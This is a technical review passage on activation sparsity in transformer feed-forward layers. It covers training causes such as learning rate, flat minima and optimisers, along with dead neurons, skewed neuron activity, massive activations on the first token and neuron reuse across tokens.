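The loss $\tfrac12cw^2$, which has one weight $w$, shows the effect of large steps. The curvature $c$ is higher in a narrower valley. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ to $(1-\eta c)w$. With $c=10$ and $\eta=0.05$, the weight halves at each step and approaches the bottom from one side. At $\eta=0.15$, it crosses to the other side at each step but still gets closer to the bottom. At $\eta=0.2$, it alternates indefinitely between two points at the same height, and at higher rates it moves farther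 from the bottom with each step.

In a real network, jumping of this kind can hold the loss roughly steady for a long time. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, the noise keeps moving the weights during this period, with a bias towards solutions that use fewer features. The longer large steps kept the loss high, the sparser the network's features became, even though no term in the loss rewarded sparsity. Peng and colleagues point out that the supporting proof covers only two-layer "diagonal" networks, with sparsity in general networks left as a conjecture.

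If the theory is right, higher learning rates should generally produce sparser layers, and they did in Li and colleagues' two-layer networks. Wild and Anderson (2024) got less clear results in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, where they trained a six-layer transformer with 32,768 ReLU neurons per layer to predict the next token of web text. The table gives the share of neurons active at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens at the end of training.

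| Peak learning rate | First layer | Third layer | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37.4% | 55.8% | 99.0% | 77.2% |
| 0.002 | 24.8% | 63.5% | 98.0% | 72.2% |
| 0.003 | 13.3% | 71.0% | 95.6% | 69.7% |
| 0.005 | 19.9% | 76.4% | 88.1% | 69.9% |

Over all layers, the share of neurons in use fell as the learning rate rose to 0.003, then levelled off. In the third layer, the share rose throughout. This is only a weak test of the theory because the table shows coverage rather than active counts, and because Wild and Anderson used the AdamW optimiser, which sets its step sizes differently from SGD.

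### Flat minima

Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ can't settle at a minimum whose curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, so large learning rates favour flat regions of the loss, where small changes in the weights make little difference. Peng and colleagues argued in 2023 that sparsity is one way for a network to reach such regions. A small change to an active neuron's input weights changes the network's output, but the same change has no effect if the neuron's input is well below zero. With fewer active neurons, a disturbance has fewer routes to the output. Peng and colleagues connect this to robustness against small, deliberately harmful changes to the network's hidden values rather than its input.

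A network could also become flat by shrinking the inputs to its layers or the weights that carry disturbances forward, so Peng and colleagues have to rule these out. They point to LayerNorm, which rescales each token's vector before it enters the layer, and to earlier evidence that weights tend to grow during training. They also found that a layer's first weight matrix doesn't suppress some directions far more than others. In T5 and the Vision Transformer, most of the relevant non-zero eigenvalues were within a factor of 100 of each other. Their proof covers ordinary training only for simple networks with LayerNorm. For transformers, it assumes some random disturbance during training, such as dropout, which zeroes random units. Li and colleagues did train their T5 models with dropout.

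Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, replaced the earlier bounds with an exact equation. A simplified calculation for one token shows where it comes from. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to neuron $i$'s activation. The squared gradient for all the layer's input weights is then

$$\sum_{i\ \text{active}} g_i^2\,\|x\|^2=n_t\,\overline{g^2}\,\|x\|^2,$$

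where $n_t$ is the number of active neurons and $\overline{g^2}$ is the average of $g_i^2$ over them. For a well-trained model with cross-entropy loss, the average squared gradient is close to the total curvature $C$, which gives

$$n_t\approx\frac{C}{\overline{g^2}\,\|x\|^2}.$$

The exact version replaces $C$ with a weighted sum of curvature measures for several losses. If the numerator doubles during training while the denominator grows tenfold, the active count falls to a fifth of its initial value.

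Because the two sides are always equal, the equation can't show by itself that flatness causes sparsity. That depends on how training changes each term. Peng and colleagues measured both and found that the denominator grew faster than the numerator. This explains the falling count, but it suggests that the layers became sparse mainly because their inputs and gradients grew, rather than because training took them to ever flatter regions.

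Experiments that change the terms directly are better evidence. Peng and colleagues added a different trainable bias vector to each token before every feed-forward layer, to strengthen the gradient noise that drives training towards flat regions. They also set a minimum for LayerNorm's scaling parameters, to enlarge the inputs, and replaced ReLU with a function whose slope changes gradually. Together these changes improved sparsity by at least 36% at inference and 50% in training, relative to ordinary transformers on ImageNet-1K and C4. If these figures are proportional cuts in non-zero activations, a layer with 10% of its neurons active would have about 6.4% active at inference.

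The theory correctly predicted the direction of the combined effect, but the new activation function could have changed sparsity for reasons unrelated to flatness. The 2023 paper reported similar gains on the same datasets with earlier modifications, so it is better to treat the two sets of results as one line of evidence than as independent confirmations.

### Training data and model shape

*Sparsing Law* (2024) examined how sparsity depends on choices made before training. It measured sparsity by truncation, allowing perplexity to rise by at most 1%.

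Sparsity followed a convergent power law in the amount of training data, meaning that it approached a limit and the remaining gap shrank as a power of the amount of data. ReLU was better than SiLU for achieving sparsity, and models that were narrow for their depth appeared to have an advantage. The number of parameters had little effect. The researchers used these findings to train a 2.4-billion-parameter model that reached 93.52% sparsity and ran 4.1 times as fast as its dense version.

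The advantage of narrow, deep models agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that deeper T5 models are sparser. Li and colleagues also found that a smaller percentage of neurons was active in wider T5 models, but they widened only the feed-forward layers and kept the token vectors the same length, so this need not contradict the advantage of narrow models. Wild and Anderson also found that the percentage fell when they increased the number of neurons per layer from 8,192 to 32,768. They found no clear effect of depth on the number of neurons active per token in models of 6, 10 and 14 layers, so depth may matter only in some architectures or over a wider range of depths.

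The effect of more data on sparsity is hard to isolate, because a model that sees more data usually also trains for more steps. Li and colleagues found that a Vision Transformer was about as sparse when trained on ImageNet-1k as on ImageNet-21k, which has around ten times as many images. This suggests that the variety of the data has little effect on its own.

### Neurons that switch off

A layer can also have few active neurons per token because many of its neurons no longer activate on any input. Wild and Anderson measured this in their six-layer model by recording which neurons were active at least once in the first training batch and which were active in a batch at the end of training.

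| Layer | Used in first batch | Switched on | Switched off | Used at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97.0% | 0.05% | 83.8% | 13.2% |
| Second | 93.2% | 1.7% | 15.6% | 79.3% |
| Third | 90.9% | 2.6% | 22.5% | 71.0% |
| Fourth | 89.0% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 73.1% |
| Fifth | 88.2% | 8.5% | 10.6% | 86.1% |
| Last | 87.5% | 12.2% | 3.8% | 95.6% |

About 27,500 of the first layer's 32,768 neurons switched off. In the last layer, about 1,250 switched off and 4,000 switched on. Switching off can't be the main source of sparsity in general, because only 3.0% of the last layer's neurons were active per token, even though almost all of them were active for at least one token in the batch.

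The first-layer figure also varies between runs. Another run with the same number of neurons ended with 22.7% of the first layer in use instead of 13.2%.

#### Whether the model still needs them

A neuron that is inactive for 8,192 tokens may be rarely active, like the least active neurons in T5, rather than dead. Inactive neurons can also become active again, because their inputs change as the embeddings and attention layers below them train.

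Wild and Anderson tested whether the silent neurons still mattered. After 50,000 of a million training steps, they identified the neurons that were inactive throughout one batch, about 30% of the total, and held them at zero for the rest of training. Accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of ordinary training. When they instead held a random 30% at zero, performance collapsed.

The test is good evidence that neurons unused at that point contribute nothing measurable later, including any that activate only rarely. The random mask is not a very demanding control, because most of the neurons it removes are in use. A stricter control would mask the same number of neurons that were active on only a few tokens in the batch.

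The unused neurons may have been useful earlier. Wild and Anderson trained a new model in which each layer had only as many neurons as the previous model had ended up using. Similar shares went unused again, although the new model should have used nearly all its neurons if those counts had reflected how much capacity each layer needed.

| Layer | Neurons available, first model | Used | Neurons available, second model | Used |
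|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32,768 | 22.7% | 7,455 | 18.2% |
| Third | 32,768 | 69.4% | 22,743 | 70.6% |
| Last | 32,768 | 98.2% | 32,200 | 98.5% |

The second model also performed substantially worse. Starting with fewer neurons hurts performance, while removing unused neurons after 50,000 steps doesn't. Wild and Anderson suggest that only a certain fraction of random starting weights suits the features each layer learns. On that view, a wide layer helps early in training because it offers more starting points.

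#### Whether switching off is accidental

Wild and Anderson think ReLU neurons die during training as the model converges on a smaller set of features. They doubt the usual explanation, which is that an unusual batch produces a large update that pushes a neuron below zero on every input. Few neurons died in the first 8,000 steps, even though those steps included the peak learning rate, and many died afterwards.

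But the learning rate hardly fell afterwards. It peaked at step 5,000 and then declined along a cosine curve. If that curve spanned the full million steps, the rate was still over 99% of its peak at step 50,000, by which time the number of neurons in use had stabilised. The delay is hard to explain if neurons die at a constant rate whenever updates are large, but large updates may still have helped switch them off.

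### Optimisers and dead neurons

Ren and Liu (2025), in *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity*, avoided mistaking rarely active neurons for dead ones by using an artificial language small enough to test completely. Each text has five characters drawn from an alphabet of five, so there are only 3,125 possible texts, and any neuron that is inactive on all of them is truly dead.

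The transformers trained in these experiments had token vectors of 8 to 64 numbers and four times as many neurons per layer. The smallest model activated over 40% of its neurons on an average text, and the largest activated about 15%. Nearly 10% of the largest model's neurons were dead. The number of dead neurons rose in sudden jumps that closely coincided with loss spikes, which are brief periods when the model's error rises sharply and then recovers.

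The choice of optimiser had a large effect on loss spikes and dead neurons. With SGD and momentum, which averages recent gradients, Ren and Liu saw no loss spikes and no increase in dead neurons. RMSprop was unstable and left more neurons dead than Adam, their default optimiser. AdamW behaved much like Adam. When they made Adam average gradients over a much shorter period, the spikes became more severe and the number of dead neurons fluctuated more.

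Ren and Liu attribute this to "second-order gradient information", which here means a running average of squared gradients, not second derivatives. Leaving out minor corrections, Adam changes each weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v},$$

where $m$ is a running average of the gradient and $v$ of its square. Suppose a weight's gradient has been close to zero for a long time and then suddenly becomes $g$. With the default settings, $m$ becomes $0.1g$ and $v$ becomes $0.001g^2$, so the weight moves by about $3.2\eta$. With the shorter average, $m$ is $0.99g$ and the weight moves by about $31\eta$. RMSprop, with Ren and Liu's setting, would move it by $10\eta$. The size of $g$ cancels out, so even a small gradient causes a large step if it follows a quiet period. SGD has no such effect, because its steps are proportional to the gradient.

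A jump of that size could push a neuron below zero on every input at once, which would explain why neurons die in groups during loss spikes. That would support the explanation that sparsity is accidental, which Wild and Anderson question. But the timing doesn't establish causation, and dead neurons can't cause every loss spike, since Ren and Liu also saw spikes in models without feed-forward layers. The largest models here have 256 neurons per layer, compared with 32,768 in Wild and Anderson's, so the same process may not dominate at larger sizes.

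### Causes that remain confounded

The learning rate is the clearest example of a confounded cause. Raising it makes steps larger, increases the effect of gradient noise, keeps training from settling in narrow minima and makes neurons more likely to become inactive. A sparser model at a higher learning rate is therefore consistent with the noise theory, the flat-minima theory and accidental neuron death. Separating these explanations would require experiments that change one effect while holding the others fixed.

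The effects of optimiser and architecture are also hard to separate. The noise and flat-minima theories mainly describe SGD, but Li and colleagues found that SGD couldn't train T5 or the Vision Transformer effectively, so they compared optimisers on ResNets, a family of convolutional image networks. ResNets trained with Adam had fewer active neurons than those trained with SGD in some layers and about the same number in others. SGD therefore produces sparsity too, so Adam's large steps can't be the only cause. But the ResNets trained with Adam were slightly less accurate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the optimiser completely.

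Training doesn't make every ReLU layer sparse. Every ResNet layer had more than 10% of its neurons active. In MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention, the layers that combine information across positions kept more than 50% active after training. Li and colleagues suspect that these layers, with 384 neurons, were too narrow. When they removed the residual connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output, from one feed-forward layer of T5-Large, that layer's sparsity changed markedly and the other layers' changed a little, so a complete explanation of sparsity has to include the architecture as well as the gradients.

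It is also unclear how far these theories apply to current language models. Most of the arguments depend on ReLU blocking the gradient when a neuron is inactive, which SiLU doesn't do. Yet Szatkowski and colleagues found that SwiGLU models also tolerate the removal of many activations, even when they haven't been trained for sparsity. In a 2026 paper, Peng and colleagues partly extend the theory by counting the neurons whose activation function has a non-zero slope. With ReLU, these are exactly the active neurons. SiLU's slope is almost never exactly zero, so for a SwiGLU model this count would need a cut-off, as would the count of active neurons.

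## How activity is spread over neurons, tokens and positions

In T5, the most active neurons fire tens of thousands of times as often as the least active ones. Some tokens also activate more than ten times as many neurons as the average token. Part of the variation between tokens depends on their position in the text, and the first token is an extreme case.

### Activation rates in T5 and OPT

Li and colleagues found no dead neurons in the first encoder layer of T5-Base. A few of its 3,072 neurons were active on around 50% of tokens, but about 93.5% were active on less than 10%, and 99% were active on more than 1%. Roughly 2,840 neurons were therefore active on between 1% and 10% of tokens.

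Nine in ten neurons have activation rates within a factor of ten of each other, although the extremes are far apart. The low average in T5 therefore doesn't come from a small group of neurons that are always active. Li and colleagues report that the other layers look similar.

The OPT models, which also use ReLU, have a much less even spread. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons were dead, meaning they were never active. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and the layers with the most dead neurons were also where the remaining neurons fired least often. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their other neurons fired less often. The exception was the 350-million-parameter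 model, which had no dead neurons. It applies normalisation after each block instead of before it, so the placement of normalisation may affect how activity is spread.

Some neurons have low activation rates because they respond to rare words. Voita and colleagues counted 5,351 token detectors in the largest model. A token detector is active on at least 95% of the occurrences of a few tokens, and those tokens account for at least 95% of its activity. The tokens are usually variants of one word. A detector's activation rate is therefore close to the frequency of its tokens. If "weather" and its variants make up one token in 10,000, their detector is active on about 0.01% of tokens.

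### Hot and cold neurons

Differences in activation rate help run a large model on a home computer, where the graphics card's fast memory is too small for the whole model. In *PowerInfer*, Song, Mi and colleagues (2024) kept the weights of frequently active neurons on the graphics card and left the others to the main processor. To choose the neurons, they recorded activity on about a million tokens of Wikipedia text. They called the neurons that together produced 80% of all activations hot, and the rest cold. The table gives the share of neurons that were hot.

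| Model | Activation function | In one layer | In the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | ReLU | 26% | 17% |
| Llama 2 70B, ReLU version | gated ReLU | 43% | 26% |
| Llama 2 70B | SwiGLU | 69% | 75% |

If every neuron were active at the same rate, the share would be 80%, so activity in the SwiGLU model is spread almost evenly. This is partly because more neurons are active per token in SwiGLU models. Song and colleagues estimate a sparsity of 43% for Llama 2 13B, counting a neuron as inactive if skipping it affects perplexity by less than 1%. With 57% of neurons active, at least 46% would have to be hot, because no neuron can be active more than once per token.

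A hot neuron in this sense can still be inactive on most tokens, although Song and colleagues describe hot neurons as consistently active. OPT-30B has an average sparsity of 97%. If 17% of its neurons produce 80% of the activations, those neurons are active on about 14% of tokens on average, and the cold ones on about 0.7%. Song and colleagues don't report these two rates, which are calculated here from their figures.

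The whole-model figures also combine differences between neurons with differences between layers. In the first 24 of OPT-30B's 48 layers, fewer than 1% of neurons were active, so most of the model's hot neurons must be in the second half. This would lower the share of hot neurons in the whole model even if activity within each layer were no more concentrated.

Song and colleagues found that the ranking of neurons by activity was stable across tasks. The 20% most active neurons overlapped by over 90% between datasets testing knowledge, truthfulness and reasoning, whereas unrelated rankings would overlap by about 20%. But *Make LLM Inference Affordable to Everyone* (2025) reports that about 52% of the neurons initially classed as hot changed their activity during inference, and that a fixed division performed 1.63 times worse than an ideal one. These results are compatible because a neuron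 can keep its rank over a whole dataset while its activity varies within individual texts.

### Whether the rates follow a power law

Song and colleagues describe the distribution of activity as a power law. Under a power law, the number of neurons with a rate near $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$, with the same exponent $\alpha$ over the whole range. They base this description on cumulative curves of the share of activations against the share of neurons, rather than on a fitted exponent.

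Many distributions besides a power law produce a steep cumulative curve. In OPT-30B, 26% of neurons account for 80% of the activity. A power law with an exponent of about 2.2 would produce this split, but so would a layer with only two rates, where 26% of neurons are 11 times as active as the others. In the gated ReLU model, 43% of neurons account for 80% of the activity. This is almost exactly what an exponential distribution would give (44%), and that distribution has no power-law tail. Activity in the SwiGLU model is even less concentrated than it would be if rates were spread uniformly between zero and some maximum, which would give 55%.

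The T5 figures allow a more direct test. Under a power law, the number of neurons changes by the same factor, $10^{1-\alpha}$, from each tenfold range of rates to the next. In T5's first layer, at most 1% of neurons have rates between 0.1% and 1%, about 92.5% have rates between 1% and 10%, and 6.5% have higher rates. No single exponent can produce both the first change, a rise of at least ninetyfold, and the second, a fall by a factor of 14. The neurons above 10% could still follow a power law, but their rates only reach about 50%, which is too narrow a range to tell a power law from the alternatives.

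There is also a theoretical argument for a power law. *Understanding Artificial Neural Network's Behavior from Neuron Activation Perspective* (2024) models how a neuron's total number of activations changes as the sample grows. It assumes that the chance of moving from $k$ activations to $k+1$ is proportional to $k+b$, where $b$ is a constant, and that the reverse move has a chance proportional to $k+1+b$. In equilibrium, these moves balance:

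$$(k+b)\,P(k)=(k+1+b)\,P(k+1),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(k)\propto\frac{1}{k+b}.$$

This is approximately a power law with an exponent between 0 and 1. But a running total can't go down, so it isn't clear what the reverse move represents. The prediction also fits T5 poorly. With any exponent in that range, there should be at least 0.7 times as many neurons with rates between 10% and 50% as between 1% and 10%, but T5 has 0.07 times as many.

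"Skewed" is therefore a better description than "power law" for the ReLU models, and the SwiGLU model is barely even skewed by this measure.

### Two peaks in a gated model

Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis*, found a different pattern in Llama 2 7B. They counted a neuron as active on a token if its activation was among the layer's 1,000 largest in magnitude. Most neurons were active on a small share of tokens, with the distribution peaking near 7%, but a smaller group were active on nearly every token. They use this division to convert the layer into a mixture-of-experts, placing the neurons that are active most often in an expert that every token uses.

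The definition of an active neuron largely determines where the lower peak falls. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, so selecting 1,000 on every token fixes the average rate at 9.1%. If every neuron had a rate of either 7% or 100%, about 250 would have to be always active to give that average. In their main experiments, Pei and colleagues select only ten neurons per token, which fixes the average at 0.09%. They report similar patterns with smaller selections. But with a selection of ten, at most ten neurons could be active on every token, and the lower peak would have to move to 0.1% or below.

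The upper peak is more informative, because a top-k rule doesn't require any neuron to be selected every time. Selection does depend on each neuron's typical magnitude, though. A neuron whose activation is always close to 3 will be selected on every token if the cut-off is usually around 1. But it then always contributes about $3v_i$ to the layer's output, which is much the same as adding a constant vector. A neuron that varies between 0 and 2 would be selected less often but carry more information about the text.

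*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identified a small set of "keystone" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose activations were large on average and varied little between tokens. Most other neurons had activations that were either near zero or highly variable. These statistics come from only four prompts, though the prompts were chosen to differ from one another.

The two peaks don't contradict the single broad hump in T5, because the two studies counted activations differently. Li and colleagues counted every positive activation in a ReLU model, however small, while Pei and colleagues counted only the k largest in a SwiGLU model. To find out whether the models themselves differ, a researcher would have to apply the top-k rule to T5 as well.

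### How much the active count varies between tokens

Cetin and colleagues counted active neurons on about a million tokens ($2^{20}$) in their 1.5-billion-parameter model with the recommended penalty. The model averages 29 active neurons per layer, out of 5,632. The highest count in a layer was often more than ten times that layer's average, with no consistent pattern from layer to layer.

Independent neurons would almost never produce such counts. Under the equal-rate baseline, a layer with an average of 29 has a standard deviation of

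$$\sqrt{29\times(1-29/5632)}\approx 5.4.$$

If neurons activated independently and at equal rates, with an average of 29 active per token, nearly all tokens would activate between 13 and 45 neurons, and the highest count in a million tokens would be just under 60. A count of 290, ten times the average, is about 49 standard deviations above the average. Cetin and colleagues don't make this comparison. Unequal activation rates would only make the distribution narrower, so some tokens must raise the activity of many neurons together.

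The maximum doesn't show how common high counts are. One token with 290 active neurons among a million ordinary ones would add less than 0.1 to a variance of about 29, so the layer could have an extreme maximum even if its neurons looked independent on almost every other token.

The storage format that Cetin and colleagues use in training gives a rough indication of how unevenly activity is spread over tokens. It holds up to 128 active neurons per token, and tokens that exceed this limit go into a separate, uncompressed store with room for one eighth of the tokens. If neurons activated independently, 128 would be 18 standard deviations above the average, and practically no token would exceed the limit. But the store is also sized to allow for sudden changes in sparsity during training, so the share of tokens over the limit is probably well below one eighth.

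The ratio of the maximum to the average is hard to compare between models because it depends on how sparse they are. The same model without a penalty averages 911 active neurons per layer, so its maximum can be at most about six times the average, which would be every neuron in the layer.

### Which tokens activate the most neurons

Cetin and colleagues also averaged the counts for each token in the vocabulary, leaving out tokens that appeared fewer than about 64 times. The tokens with the lowest averages included parts of web addresses ("doi", "nlm", "nih" and "gov") and of contractions ("doesn" and "couldn"). Those with the highest included "Vermont", "Greeks", "formaldehyde", "loud" and "enduring". They conclude that the model uses more neurons on tokens that carry more information, and fewer where the next token is easy to predict.

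These examples fit that explanation, but they also fit others. "Nlm", "nih" and "gov" often appear together in the web address of the US National Library of Medicine, so their context is nearly the same each time. Their low counts could reflect this repeated context, the frequency of the tokens or the predictability of what follows. A better test would compare the same token in contexts where the next token is easy to predict and contexts where it is hard. The extremes of a long list also don't show how strong the relationship is across ordinary tokens.

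Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Brains are Also Adaptive Brains*, related predictability to the similarity of activation patterns rather than to the number of active neurons. They gave Llama 3 8B pairs of texts and replaced the first 25% to 50% of one text with the opening of the other. Activations in layer 15 at a later token became more similar as the shared opening got longer. In natural text, this effect was weaker when the text was harder for the model to predict. All the predictors together explained less than a fifth of the variation.

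The type of text a model writes can also change the average number of active neurons. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) compared ordinary prompts with prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. On the algebra problems in AQuA, the average across the model was 4% lower with step-by-step prompts, at about 790,000 active neurons instead of 820,000. The paper suggests that step-by-step prompts make processing more focused. But these prompts also lead the model to write different words and longer answers, and either could lower the average without changing how the model processes a given token.

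### Neurons that respond to position

Some neurons depend more on a token's position than on the text. Voita and colleagues noticed in 2023 that certain OPT neurons were active only on the first few tokens, whatever the text, and went on to search for other neurons that depend on position. They measured the mutual information between position and activity, meaning how much knowing the position helps to predict whether the neuron is active. If $f_p$ is the share of texts in which a neuron is active at position $p$, $f$ is its overall rate and $T$ is the number of positions, the mutual information is

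$$I=\frac1T\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{f}+(1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

A neuron that is active at the same rate at every position scores zero. A neuron that is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second scores $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if it scored above 0.05 on texts of 2,048 tokens.

This cut-off excludes the type of neuron that prompted the search. A neuron that is always active on the first five tokens and never afterwards scores only about 0.017 with natural logarithms. Its score is low because it is almost always silent, which makes its activity easy to predict without knowing the position. It would have to be active on the first 18 tokens to exceed 0.05. The number of positional neurons therefore understates how many respond specifically to the start of a text.

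Many of the neurons that Voita and colleagues identified were active only within certain ranges of positions. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten of them switched on and off at regular intervals, each shifted relative to the others, so that together they covered all 2,048 positions. The patterns were the same for Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. The words at any given position differ greatly between these sources, so the neurons must be responding to position itself.

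Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more had no neurons with this regular on-off pattern. Their positional neurons followed broader patterns, such as being active only before or only after a certain position. In small models, the regular pattern appeared after 300,000 training batches but not after 150,000.

OPT adds a vector for each position to the token's own vector, which gives the neurons direct access to position. Llama-type models include position only when they compute attention, so the same patterns may not occur in them. However, a small model that Voita and colleagues trained without position information still developed strongly positional neurons, though none with the regular on-off pattern. Neurons that distinguish early tokens from late ones are therefore likely to exist in current models too.

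### The start of a text

Cetin and colleagues found that the number of active neurons in their model was much higher on the first tokens of a text and then fell rapidly. They suggest that the model needs more computation when there is little earlier text to draw on. Each text has 2,048 positions, so the average for the first position is based on only about 512 of the million tokens.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of position from the effect of the tokens that tend to occur there. If the texts begin where documents begin, the first tokens will often be titles, names or capitalised words, which may activate many neurons at any position. Position could also affect the ranking of tokens. Suppose a word appears 64 times, three of them at the start of a text with 500 active neurons, and otherwise activates the usual 29. Its average would be 51, so the word itself would seem to activate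 unusually many neurons. Comparing the same token at different positions could separate the two effects.

A few positions can also distort a test of whether neurons activate independently. If the first token in each 2,048-token sequence activated 500 neurons and the neurons were otherwise independent, the variance of the active count would be about 137 instead of 29, and almost all of the excess would come from that one token. Dropping the first few positions, or shuffling activity only among tokens at the same position, would remove this effect.

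#### Very large values on the first token

The first token is also unusual in the size of its activations. In many language models, a few entries of its vector, called massive activations, become hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. They occur in the vector passed between blocks rather than in the feed-forward layer's neurons, but the feed-forward layers usually produce them.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, separated the effect of position from that of token identity by placing nearly every token in the vocabulary at the start of a text. In seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of tokens produced massive activations there, but the same tokens rarely did so at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters that the models had seldom seen in training.

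The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layer applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text. Sun and colleagues found that this moves its vector towards one particular direction. In one or two early feed-forward layers, a few neurons respond very strongly to that direction because their two input vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$, are nearly parallel. For large positive inputs, SiLU hardly changes the value, so the activation is roughly

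$$a_i\approx(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x),$$

which grows with the square of the input. If both dot products are 3, the activation is about 8.6, and if both are 30, it is 900. Large output weights then pass the result on to the token's vector.

Other experiments support this account. When *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed the first feed-forward layer's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the massive activations disappeared. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) traced the large values in its models to the feed-forward hidden layer, where the gate and up-projection values are multiplied.

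However, massive activations also occur without SwiGLU. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different designs, the largest value was 3,818 with SwiGLU and 3,369 with an ordinary GELU layer. Normalising each block's output as well as its input reduced the largest value to 520, and the model predicted text slightly better. Massive activations are therefore a side effect of common design choices, and models can work well without them.

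Full stops and line breaks can also produce massive activations later in a text, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves, much as the first token does. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found them on "Summer" and the first full stop in "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", but not on the other words.

#### What this does to counts and co-activation

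The first token can appear to have many active neurons or few depending on how active neurons are counted, because one very large activation can reduce the top-p count to 1 without lowering a threshold count. The high counts that Cetin and colleagues found at the start of texts may have the same cause as the very large values that Sun and colleagues studied, but neither study tested this. The penalty in Cetin and colleagues' model also discourages large activations.

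The first token can make unrelated neurons appear to fire as a group. Sun and colleagues found that, once massive activations have formed, normalisation makes the vectors of all affected tokens nearly identical. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for every input. A feed-forward layer that receives nearly the same vector should activate nearly the same neurons, whatever the text is about.

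The first token could account for most of some neurons' activity. Voita and colleagues had to exclude the marker that opens each text from their search for token detectors, because many neurons were active on it more often than on all other tokens combined. Two neurons that are active only on the first token of every 2,048-token text would each have an activation rate of about 0.05%. They would always fire together, so their lift would be 2,048, but leaving out the first token would remove all of their co-activation.

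## Whether the same neurons fire again on later tokens

In 2023, Mirzadeh and colleagues measured aggregated sparsity in OPT-6.7B on passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. On average, about 50% of neurons were never active in the first 150 tokens. The model's average sparsity is 97%, so the equal-rate baseline, $s^t$, predicts that only about 1% would remain inactive.

The 50% is an average over layers, which makes this comparison misleading. Suppose half of a model's layers had 0.5% of their neurons active per token and the other half had 5.5%. The overall average would be 3%, but about 24% of neurons would be unused after 150 tokens, even if all neurons within each layer had the same activation rate. Mirzadeh and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing layers 8 and 24 separately, using each layer's own sparsity for $s$. In both layers, more neurons stayed unused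 over the first 256 tokens than the baseline predicted. Under the baseline, a single layer would have half its neurons unused after 150 tokens only if its activation rate were 0.46%.

Skipping unused neurons can speed up speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and a large model checks them together. The large model can skip any neuron that is inactive on all of the proposed tokens. With 16 proposed tokens, Mirzadeh and colleagues put the speed-up over ordinary speculative decoding at 1.27 times, compared with 1.20 times if activity were random. With 64 tokens, the speed-up was about 1.14 times, compared with almost none if activity were random.

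### Lasting differences and reuse within a text

A neuron can go unused in a text because it rarely fires in any text, or because it fires mainly in other texts. Suppose neuron A fires on 1% of tokens in every text, while neuron B fires on 10% of tokens in one text out of ten and never in the rest. Both fire on 1% of tokens overall. In a text of 150 tokens, the chance of never firing is 22% for A and 90% for B.

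Only an unused share above the own-rate baseline is evidence of neurons like B, which fire mostly in particular texts or in short runs of tokens.

Differences in how often neurons fire could alone produce Mirzadeh and colleagues' result. In a hypothetical layer where 10% of neurons are active on 26% of tokens and the other 90% on 0.4%, the average rate is 3%, and 49% of neurons would be unused after 150 tokens. Real rates may be less unequal. Song and colleagues found that 26% of the neurons in a layer of OPT-30B produced 80% of its activations. If the neurons within each of these two groups fired equally often and the average rate was 3%, about 22% would be unused after 150 tokens. Differences within each group would raise this figure, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from reuse within a text.

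#### The weight-reuse test

Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested whether the neurons already used in a text were enough to continue it. The model processed 128 tokens normally. Over the next 128, it alternated between stretches of normal processing and stretches using only the output weights it had already loaded. With a stretch length of 16, for example, it processed 16 tokens normally and the next 16 without loading new weights. Perplexity rose only slightly, but it rose noticeably when they chose the available neurons at random.

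This is good evidence that a system can save memory transfers by keeping recently used weights. It is weaker evidence that reuse depends on the text, because a randomly selected control group leaves out many neurons that are active in every text. No neuron in the hypothetical layer above responds to what the text is about. Yet the 46% of neurons active in the first 128 tokens would account for 93% of later activity, while a random 46% would account for only 46% of it. A better control would be the neurons loaded while reading an unrelated text of the same length.

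### Tokens, sequences and batches

Wild and Anderson (2024) measured the share of neurons in a six-layer ReLU transformer that were active on an average token, at least once in a sequence of 512 tokens, and at least once in a batch of 16 sequences. The last column gives the sequence figure as a share of the batch figure.

| Layer | One token | One sequence | Batch of 16 | Sequence as share of batch |
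|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% | 92% |
| Second | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% | 90% |
| Third | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% | 83% |
| Fourth | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% | 74% |
| Fifth | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% | 59% |
| Last | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% | 61% |

Under the equal-rate baseline, practically every neuron in every layer would fire at least once in a single sequence. Even in the fifth layer, which has the lowest rate, the chance of a neuron not firing in 512 tokens would be $0.974^{512}$, or about 1.4 in a million. The layer has 32,768 neurons, so the expected number unused is 0.05, but the actual number was about 16,000.

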